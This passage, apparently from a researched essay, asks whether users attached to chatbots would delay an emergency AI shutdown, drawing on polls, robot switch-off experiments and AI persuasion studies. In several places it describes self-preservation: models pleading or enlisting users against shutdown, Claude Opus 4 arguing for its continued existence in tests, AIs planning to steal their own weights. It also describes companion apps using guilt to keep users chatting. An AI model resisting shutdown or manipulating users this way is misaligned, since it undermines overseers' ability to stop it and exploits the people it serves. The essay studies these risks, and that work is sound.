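| Pets in evacuations | Often | Every household | Often unnecessary, if the pet could come | Hours or days | Most owners left |
| Phoenix the calf | No, she looked healthy | Officials, who needed access to the farm | No | Days | Reprieve |
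| Canadian ostriches | Two dead birds at first, little later | Officials, once the courts allowed it | No | 310 days | Cull |
| Covid-19 visiting bans | Yes, in hospitals and on the news | Staff at the door | Calls and video | Almost none | Worked at first, then lost support |
| TikTok | No | App stores, hosting firms and the president | Other video apps | Just over a year | Sale, with almost no interruption |
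| Emergency AI shutdown | Perhaps only the company's staff | A few employees, perhaps under orders | Another model, which the most attached may reject | Possibly minutes | Unknown |

The danger that prompts an AI shutdown might be invisible to almost everyone outside the company. This is the least encouraging feature of such a shutdown, and the TikTok and animal cases share it. In each of those three cases, the people who objected could point to something that looked harmless. This did not save the ostriches, but it helped their owners keep public sympathy for ten months.

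Having a substitute seems to matter less than one might expect. TikTok had several close competitors, and users still wanted TikTok. Nobody offered the Boards another calf, but one probably would not have satisfied them. People who love a particular thing want that thing rather than its nearest equivalent, as GPT-4o's users showed when OpenAI gave them GPT-5.

Delay depended mostly on whether somebody other than the users could postpone the action, as a court could in Canada and the president could in the United States. The care homes could act at once because nobody had to approve their decision. An emergency shutdown is least likely to be delayed this way if staff can stop the system first and answer to courts and politicians afterwards. If a minister has to sign off before staff can act, attached users and everyone else with an interest in the system can lobby the minister.

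These few cases were chosen partly because they became famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often attachment overrides danger or official orders, but they do suggest where it could. In these cases, the affected people never physically stopped a determined authority for long when it controlled the thing they were attached to.

The figures on pets transfer badly to AI because an evacuation needs every household to cooperate. If a fifth of pet owners stay at home, they are still in danger. But a company can turn off a chatbot for all its users, as the Chinese companies did when they closed their companion features, even if a fifth of those users refuse to accept that it is dangerous.

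Staff can't cut off access to an open model that people have already downloaded, so a shutdown would depend on individual cooperation, as an evacuation does. But one person who kept a dangerous model running could endanger everybody else, whereas someone who stays behind in a flood mainly endangers themselves and their rescuers.

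## How many people fear AI, and how many would defend it?

A company that runs its own servers can stop a model without asking the public, but public opinion can affect whether officials are willing to order a halt and whether the model stays off. In the United States, people who worry about AI far outnumber people who have turned to a chatbot for companionship, though some belong to both groups.

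### Most Americans are worried, but few put AI first

Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the country, while a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought the pace was too quick. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

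Quinnipiac University asked a more alarming question that month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Some of that 73% may still think extinction very unlikely, because the question was only about what AI "could potentially" do. When the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

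*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that fewer than one in ten of the voters who expected AI to end humanity named it as one of their two most important issues. Across the whole sample, only 6% named AI, and a quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. Some of that quarter may have thought politicians could do nothing about it, and others may have been more worried about expenses such as rent.

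*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys that recruited people at random. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Ipsos's October survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good", while the other 81% gave neither answer.

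Support for stopping AI development depends on what else people can choose. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do. 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Yet according to Common Dreams, Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found that over two-thirds supported a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence. Many people who prefer slowing down would probably also accept a pause if someone proposed one.

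None of these questions concerns switching off a system that people already use. The closest comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that voters of both parties thought companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes the sample as 1,007 likely voters from web panels, questioned on 10 and 11 June. Roser left out polls that used online panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased. The bigger limitation is that support for being able to shut AI down does not tell us when a particular voter would support doing it.

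Opinion also varies between countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found Americans more pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and online disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. If an American company stopped a model worldwide, many of the users who lost it would live in countries where the public was less afraid of AI.

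### Would people give an AI legal rights?

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans about *sentient* AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pleasure or pain. In its 2023 surveys, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) explains that the survey series behind the 38% figure counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves out anyone who answers "no opinion". The share of all adults who support legal rights is therefore probably lower than 38%, and some of those supporters are lukewarm.

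More importantly, the question was about a hypothetical system. In the institute's next survey, of 1,099 adults in November and December 2024, only 17% thought sentient AI already existed, while 45% thought it did not and 38% were unsure. Someone who would give rights to a sentient AI but thinks today's chatbots feel nothing has no rights-based reason to oppose a shutdown.

A legal right also doesn't have to be a right to stay switched on. People might have been thinking of protection from cruelty, which would do little to prevent an emergency shutdown, whereas Bengio and Elmoznino warned about a right to survive.

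In the same 2024 survey, 66% of respondents supported banning the development of sentient AI. Support was 58% in 2021, but the institute has published both 62% and 69% for 2023, so how steadily it has grown is unclear. Pauketat and colleagues also asked the questions of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Only 57% of that group supported a ban, even though Prolific had matched them to the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

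A person can consistently support both a ban on sentient AI and legal rights for it, just as they can want to close puppy farms and also want the law to protect the puppies already born there. Someone who thinks a sentient AI could suffer has a reason to stop companies from making one and a reason to protect it if they do.

People can fear AI and also sympathise with it. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 11% would have been both concerned about human survival and in favour of rights for sentient AI, because 73% and 38% add up to 111%. The surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, so this is only an illustration, but the overlap could easily be much larger.

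A teacher could honestly say that she is very concerned about future AI, that she talks to a companion chatbot every night, and that she would give legal rights to a system that could really suffer, though she doubts that hers can. We couldn't predict from any of these answers what she would do if the company stopped her companion because its underlying model had attacked a bank.

### Do attached users fear AI less?

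If people who love a chatbot were much less afraid of AI than everyone else, a warning might not work on them. There is very little direct evidence about this.

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 5% of US adults had used AI for companionship and 15% for personal advice. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reported that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and about a quarter used them every day. Five per cent of US adults is about 13 million people, far more than the 22,000 or so who had signed the GPT-4o petition. But many of them may have tried a companion once out of curiosity, so the figure doesn't measure how many are attached to one.

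Companion users would be hard to compare with the rest of the public in an ordinary poll. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March, so 5% would be about 70 of them. A percentage based on 70 people has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. If 73% of all adults were worried about human survival, a figure of 65% among companion users could easily be due to chance.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a pattern that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future. This doesn't show that the daily users are the fearful ones, since most of the fear could be among other people in those countries. Young adults have taken up AI fastest, yet the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% of adults under 30 expected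 it to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over, though more of the older group were unsure.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to remove fear of it in any simple way. Pauketat and colleagues' comparison of the Sentience Institute's two samples implies that people who read and watched more about AI felt less threatened by it, while people with more direct experience, such as having talked to an AI, felt more threatened.

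All of these measures group together very different users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) breaks down the answers of 1,320 adults by how much they use AI, but an accountant who uses a chatbot all day and a widower who talks to one all evening might both count as heavy users.

General fear of AI might not matter much to the widower. Many Americans disapprove of Congress but like their own representative, and a person could feel the same way about AI and their own companion. A person could also fear AI and still defend a model if they mainly fear its misuse by other people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of adults were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own. If hackers had misused a popular model, some of its users would probably say the police should catch the hackers and leave the model alone.

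### When can a small group outweigh a large one?

In ordinary politics, a small group that cares intensely can defeat a much larger one that cares less. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When each member of a small group has a lot to lose, organising is worth their time, but when each member of a large group has only a little at stake, most leave the work to others.

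Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, and its representative has to vote on a bill that would make it easier to shut down AI systems. Of these voters, 60,000 like the bill, but only one in 200 of them, or 300 people, would change their vote at the next election over it. Another 1,000 voters are attached to a chatbot and oppose the bill, and half of them, or 500 people, would change their vote over it. A representative who thinks only about re-election would therefore vote against the bill.

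Companies face a similar calculation. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, that gave subscribers who were vaguely worried about AI no reason to cancel, but some who loved the model might well have cancelled if OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI heard much more from the people who wanted it back.

But intensity does not guarantee success. Congress passed the TikTok law and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite users' protests.

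A visible danger could change the representative's vote even if no attached user changed their mind. Suppose that a model has just disabled the hospitals in the invented district, and that one in 20 of the bill's 60,000 supporters would now vote on the issue. There would be 3,000 such voters for the bill and still 500 against it, so the representative's safest choice would be to support it. The company would also have to consider customers who might leave if it put the model back online.

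American opinion in September 2026 is a weak test of this, because warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in a poll on 18–21 September. But Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the 55% it found in March. The warnings may have drawn attention to AI risk without changing how people saw AI in their own lives. An attack that closed local hospitals would presumably change that view more.

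Attention could also divide people. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If a shutdown became a partisan issue, users attached to their chatbots could gain millions of allies who had never spoken to a companion chatbot but disliked the officials who ordered the shutdown.

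Whether people believe in the danger may depend on who announces it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. That distrust might do less harm when a company declares its own product dangerous, because doing so usually loses the company money. People are more likely to doubt a company that says its product is safe. But if the model was expensive to run and due for replacement anyway, users could suspect that safety was an excuse, as the #Keep4o campaigners did.

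The advantage from a visible danger would probably fade once the hospitals were working again, much as support for the Covid-19 visiting bans did.

### Four reasons to object

People who oppose a retirement do not all want the same thing, so an emergency shutdown would affect them differently.

| Reason for objecting | What might satisfy them after a retirement | Likely response to an emergency shutdown |
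|---|---|---|
| They have lost a companion | The same model, or for some people a good copy of the character | Grief, then demands to bring the model back |
| They have lost a tool | Anything that does the job as well | Demands to restore the service until they find a substitute |
| The company has ignored their rights as customers | Notice, a choice of models, perhaps a refund | Weaker objections if they believe the reason, stronger ones if they think it is a pretext |
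| Retirement wrongs the model itself | Saved weights, or a promise to keep running it | Opposition to deletion, and possibly to the halt |

One person can have several of these reasons, and the reason people give may not be the one that motivates them. The Chinese users who spoke about intellectual property had often lost someone they loved. The consumer argument would be weaker in an emergency, because a subscription does not entitle anyone to a product that is harming other people. Even if a company refunded every customer, it would still have to deal with the ones who were grieving.

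People who had lost only a tool would be the easiest to satisfy if a substitute existed, but among the hardest if none did. Their objection might also be the most reasonable, since shutting down a tool that pharmacists rely on could hurt patients.

People who object for the model's sake seem to be the smallest of these groups, though nobody has counted them well. Unlike the others, nothing the company gives its customers would satisfy them. The group Anima Labs argued against retiring models on such grounds in November 2026. Whether this argument also applies to shutting down a dangerous system depends on why retirement is thought to be wrong.

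Someone who thinks it is wrong to destroy an AI because it is unique could support an immediate halt and campaign just as hard against deleting the weights.

If leaving a model switched off is wrong because the model has an interest in continuing to run, then an emergency shutdown wrongs it too. But the reasons for an emergency shutdown are much stronger than those for retiring an old model, because it could save lives and not just money. Someone who opposed the shutdown itself would have to think that the danger was small or unproven, or that the model's interest in running outweighed the safety of the people it threatened. Few people are likely to accept the second view.

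Another argument for retiring models gently, and perhaps for keeping some of them available, is that developers train new systems partly on text about what happened to earlier ones. A system could learn from that text that companies discard models once they stop being useful, and come to treat shutdown as something to resist. This argument doesn't require anyone to leave a dangerous model running. Gentle retirement might even make an emergency shutdown safer, if models had learned that being switched off was usually temporary.

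People who care about the model could still cause difficulties after a halt. They might accept that it should not have internet access and ask the company to run it on an isolated computer, where a few people could talk to it, rather than restore it to millions of users. Even then, the company would have to be sure that the computer was isolated and that the model could not persuade its visitors to help it.

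### From answering a poll to acting in a crisis

Everyone who expressed these attitudes was in no immediate danger and had nothing to lose by answering. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should remain under human control might react differently when their own AI companion disappears. They might also cooperate more than they expected, as many pet owners probably would if officials actually told them to evacuate.

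Many Americans fear what AI will do to the world but still use it, which shows how loosely attitudes and behaviour are connected. Americans might likewise post angrily about a shutdown but do nothing to stop it.

Polls also give everyone's answer the same weight, but in a crisis some people would matter more than others. If one adult in a thousand were willing to take serious risks to keep a model running, a poll the size of AP-NORC's would include about two of them, too few for a pollster to notice. Yet one in a thousand American adults is more than 250,000 people. Most could do little more than complain, but if the model could be downloaded, a handful with suitable computers could keep it running.

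## Would people defend a system that asks them to?

Resistance to an emergency shutdown could be stronger than retirement campaigns suggest, because a retired chatbot normally plays no part in the campaign to save it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without notice in August 2025, so the model had no chance to ask anyone for help. Its users protested on their own initiative. A dangerous system that detected an attempt to stop it might appeal to its users directly, and could do so in separate conversations with all of them at once.

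AI researchers already check whether models ask users to defend them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests whether a model resists shutdown after extra training. One test message asks the model to state for the record that it accepts being switched off. The marking instructions count a reply as resistance if the model pleads, bargains, plays on the user's guilt or "enlists the user to advocate against the shutdown". These instructions don't show how often models do any of this, but Claude Opus 4 did argue for its continued existence in Anthropic's fictional tests.

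An appeal would help the system only if people acted on it. Researchers who tested this with robots found that someone can feel sorry for a machine and still switch it off.

### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played a puzzle game for eight minutes with the iCat, a talking robot with a cat's face. Participants learned from the instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

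All 38 people in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it had been polite and good at the game, compared with 11.8 seconds when it had been pushy and bad at it. Only 8 to 11 people played with each version of the robot, so Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results with great care.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, gave people more freedom. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. About half of them then heard the robot say it was scared and plead with them not to switch it off.

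Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Eight of the 14 people who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. With a sample this small, the true share of people who would leave the robot on after such a plea could plausibly be from about 19% to 45%.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments. Bartneck's participants were told to switch the robot off, while Horstmann's could choose, and three of those who left it on gave having a choice as a reason. Horstmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people received firm orders. In one, every participant gave a robot the strongest available electric shock when told to, although many were uncomfortable. In another, everyone followed an order to smash a small robot with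 a hammer.

Half of Horstmann's participants met a version of the robot Nao that told jokes and shared personal stories, while the other half met a businesslike one. People were not significantly more likely to leave the friendly version on, although those who liked the robot more felt more stressed afterwards. Ten minutes of jokes can't produce the kind of attachment that some users felt after years with a companion, so we can't infer from this experiment how those users would respond.

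People with very negative attitudes towards robots switched Nao off just as quickly when it objected as when it didn't. A warning that made users hostile to a system might therefore make its appeals less effective, although these participants already held their attitudes before the study rather than forming them in response to a warning.

Nobody in either experiment had any reason to think the robot was dangerous. They lost nothing by leaving it on, so even slight pity could be enough to make them do so. A more recent study, *It was Tragic* (2025), did give people a safety reason of sorts. After participants had spent about two minutes sorting screws while a robotic arm watched and reacted, a researcher asked them to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". But overheating mainly endangers the arm, so this was still very different from asking people to stop a machine that was hurting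 someone.

These robots followed scripts or a hidden operator's choices, whereas a language-model chatbot could respond to a person's reasons for switching it off. In a better test, researchers would let people use a companion chatbot for a month and then ask them all to switch it off. They could tell half the people that the chatbot had harmed other users, and have it object to being switched off in half of each group. They could then see whether knowing about the danger cancels the effect of the objection.

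The robot experiments are more relevant to a company's staff than to its users, who have no off switch. A delay of 34 seconds would rarely matter to staff with half an hour to act, but a refusal could. If a lone operator were as likely to refuse as Horstmann's participants, about three in ten shutdown attempts would fail. If any of three operators could stop the system and each decided independently, all three would refuse less than 3% of the time. But the same plea might persuade all three, so it would be safer to give the switch to people who never talk to the system.

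### What happens when users say goodbye

Some companion apps already try to keep users from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and the researchers recorded how the app replied. They did this 200 times for each app.

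Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never used it. The five apps earn more when people stay longer, so commercial incentives could explain the difference even if none of the chatbots wants to survive.

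The researchers also tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each person then received one of six replies and could leave at any point.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Negative reactions among people who wrote back |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | Not measured |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 4% |
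| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 33% |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered it | 55 seconds | 11% |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 6% |
| A claim that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 21% |

All five kinds of pressure made people stay longer, but mostly because they were curious or annoyed. Guilt explained none of the effect. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and one answered the last message in the table with "you're going to stop existing lol".

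A desperate plea was therefore the least effective way to keep someone new to the chatbot talking. De Freitas and colleagues also found that needy or coercive messages most increased people's desire to quit the app and criticise it to others. Attached users could react differently, since guilt usually depends on an existing relationship and these participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Even so, chatting for another minute takes much less commitment than defending a system against the people trying to stop it.

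In the autumn of 2026, TikTok users made a joke of telling ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posting its reply. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) described one reply that recalled months of conversations about a pregnancy, a newborn's sleep and some abandoned recipes. The chatbot told the user to enjoy "that sweet baby and real life", and added, "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting."

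One repost of the trend passed 14 million views on X, but views are poor evidence of attachment. IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026) reported that Cross, the influencer whose video made the trend famous, was joking, and that some viewers took her goodbye for a real breakup. ChatGPT's replies were not attempts to survive, since deleting an app from a phone does nothing to the model, and this reply encouraged the user to leave.

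Still, the farewells show that a chatbot with a memory could make its appeal more personal. Nao could only say that it was scared, whereas ChatGPT could mention the user's baby. Some users may need little encouragement to stay. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Shaking and Crying'* (2026) described panic and heartbreak among people who chose to end relationships with AI partners.

### Could a chatbot turn sympathy into action?

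The closest evidence on whether an AI system could recruit people to defend it comes from research on petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 14,779 British adults. An AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a real petition for one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website.

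People who had this conversation were more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. The model did best when it could combine all the methods, including emotional appeals and asking people to plan when they would act.

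This is worrying because attached users already sympathise with the system, so it would only have to get them to act. If GPT-4o had asked 100,000 daily users to sign the petition to keep it, and this had worked as well as the appeals in the second study, the petition would have gained almost 20,000 signatures, nearly doubling its February 2026 total.

The real number would probably have been smaller, because the participants were paid to talk to the AI, and many of GPT-4o's users would have ignored the request or had already signed. Signing a petition is easy, and the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade an employee to disobey an order or a user to run an illegal copy. A petition by itself would not keep a dangerous model running.

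AI can also persuade people who do not start out sympathetic. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

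The AI's main advantage seemed to be the amount of information it could give. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A company that suspected a system of manipulating people could therefore reduce the risk by making the system's replies shorter and slower during an investigation, though the system would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

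Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as much as true ones did. A system accused of attacking a hospital could invent a detailed defence, and most users would have no way to check it.

These effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. One conversation is therefore unlikely to make someone defend an AI in an emergency a year later. But a companion chatbot talks to its user every day and could repeat the message.

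Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repetition of this kind in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

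Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot failed partly because it seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people whose conversations gave it more chances received more than twice as many persuasive messages and were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation.

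Some users noticed, too. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These results are mostly discouraging for a system trying to build support in advance. Few people ask a chatbot whether companies should be able to shut AI down, and users might become suspicious if it kept raising the subject. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors can look for it. A companion would have more chances to bring up shutdown than their chatbot did, because its users often talk about the relationship itself, and a question such as "Will you always be here?" could easily lead to the subject.

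Open persuasion is more worrying, and it would become much easier once a shutdown was in the news. Users would raise the subject themselves and might spend an hour discussing it with a chatbot they trusted. In debating and canvassing experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy under discussion supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. But a company could use the same technique to defend a shutdown, because a safe model might be good at explaining why the company had stopped the dangerous one, at least to users still willing to talk to it.

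### Did GPT-4o protect itself by being liked?

One interpretation of the events of August 2025 is that GPT-4o's influence on its users led them to defend it. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond well to people's emotions can influence them so much that they oppose its retirement. On this view, users' attachment is itself a safety problem, even if it makes them happy.

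The claim can mean two quite different things. The weaker version needs only an ordinary chain of causes:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on which replies people approved of.
2. People tended to approve of warm and agreeable replies, so the model produced more of them.
3. Some users became attached to it.
4. When OpenAI removed it, they protested, and OpenAI brought it back.

This chain doesn't require GPT-4o to know that it could be retired, or to care. Customers can save a popular biscuit from being discontinued in the same way. In the spring of 2025, approval training made one version so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it, which supports the first two steps. The episode also shows that the training could go wrong without any person or model planning it.

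The published evidence from the retirement doesn't support the stronger claim that GPT-4o made people fond of it in order to avoid being replaced. Users described warmth, humour and understanding, which training for user approval would produce anyway. The August removal was also a surprise, so GPT-4o would have had to anticipate it from more general knowledge of how companies treat old models.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and gave its successors settings for more warmth and enthusiasm. People's approval did more to preserve the qualities they liked than to preserve the model, which shows that popularity offers limited protection. The retirement doesn't settle the question, though, since a plan to gain protection this way can fail.

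Researchers could look for signs of a plan by telling a model that it is about to be retired, then telling it the same about a competitor's model, and comparing how strongly it argues against each retirement. They could also check whether it is friendlier to employees who could delay a shutdown than to ordinary users. Even a clear difference would not prove that the model has a goal of its own, because it could be imitating the many stories in which AIs plead for their lives.

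This distinction may not matter to a user who hears the plea, but it matters in practice to the company. Charm that comes from approval training is present from the start, so testers can measure and reduce it before release. A system with a plan might behave normally until someone threatened to stop it, then focus on the people most able to help. #Keep4o provides some evidence about charm that comes from training, but almost none about a system with a plan.

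### Stopping the system also stops its appeals

A system can't ask for help after it has been switched off. The Associated Press reported that Li Linlin, who lost her AI boyfriend in the Chinese closures, never got to say goodbye. However painful that was, her companion also had no chance to use a farewell to ask for anything.

If a shutdown comes without warning, the system has to recruit defenders beforehand, when users have little reason to think about a shutdown. A covert campaign would probably have little effect, as the basic income experiment suggests, and an open one would give the company a reason to act sooner. Ordinary attachment avoids both problems because it can build up for years without the system ever mentioning shutdown.

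A slow public dispute would be riskier, because the system could take part in it. The company could train the model to stay neutral about its own future, or pass questions about it to another model. Passing them on would closely resemble the automatic switching that infuriated GPT-4o's users, and some would see it as silencing their companion.

After a shutdown, users could also keep posting the system's final appeal for months, and it could reach millions of people who had never used the chatbot, as the joke farewells did. But a screenshot can't answer questions or adapt its argument to the reader, so it would lack much of what made the AI persuasive in these experiments. Copies of the system running elsewhere could still do both.

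## At what point could attached users delay a shutdown?

In a hypothetical case, a companion chatbot called Wren uses a model that also runs software agents for thousands of businesses. At 2:10 a.m., the company's monitors show that some agents have broken into a water utility's computers. By 2:40 the night staff have stopped the model, and Wren no longer answers. Most people attached to Wren are asleep during those 30 minutes, so if they delayed the shutdown at all, they did so months or years earlier by influencing the rules the night staff follow. Once the model is stopped, they can also try to get it restarted early.

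### Before the alarm

A company worried about angry users might write a weaker rule than OpenAI's 30-minute limit, perhaps one that requires staff to contact an executive first. That could delay a shutdown without looking like obstruction, and the users might never learn that they had influenced the rule.

Suppose a pause would cost the company $1 million in lost business, and letting a real attack continue would cost it $100 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1%, since 1% of $100 million is $1 million. If furious Wren users doubled the cost of a pause, the break-even point would rise to 2%.

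That is a small change, but it grows if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, while the utility and its customers bear the rest. The break-even point is then 10% without the users' anger and 20% with it. Attached users therefore have the most influence when the danger is uncertain and other people would bear most of the harm. Heavy fines or damages would reduce that influence, because the company would bear more of the harm.

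Companies have other reasons to hesitate. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to get them to turn off their revenue streams. It also says that companies explained away each incident in which they saw an AI planning to steal its own weights, for instance by blaming a contrived test. If that is right, attached users would only add to an existing reluctance.

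Users can also try to influence the law while legislators are still writing it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) warns that it is still unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The bills before Congress set different thresholds. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies to risks such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

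An organised group could ask for a higher threshold, or for a hearing before any order takes effect, and either could delay a halt. It could also ask for a prompt explanation or a guarantee that the company will keep the weights, which would not delay one. PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Kill Switch Act* already lists similar duties to notify affected users when practicable and to preserve the weights.

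### Who can order a halt in late 2026?

| Who | What they can do now | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Stop, restrict or withhold its own models | It judges its own product |
| The European Commission | Have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The procedure is built for investigations, not for minutes |
| The US government | Restrict foreign access through export controls | Congress has not passed a dedicated shutdown power |
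| California | Require companies to report serious incidents | The power to order a shutdown is only a recommendation |

Of these, only the company could in practice stop Wren by 2:40. Two companies held back their own models in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). On 30 November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

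Neither decision took a model away from users. GPT-6.1 Astra had no attached users when OpenAI shelved it. Both cases are therefore poor evidence about how a company would treat a popular model already in use.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced a pause in the release of its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, so the pause may not explain the whole rise. Investors might also react differently if the company stopped a model that customers were paying for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but said the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

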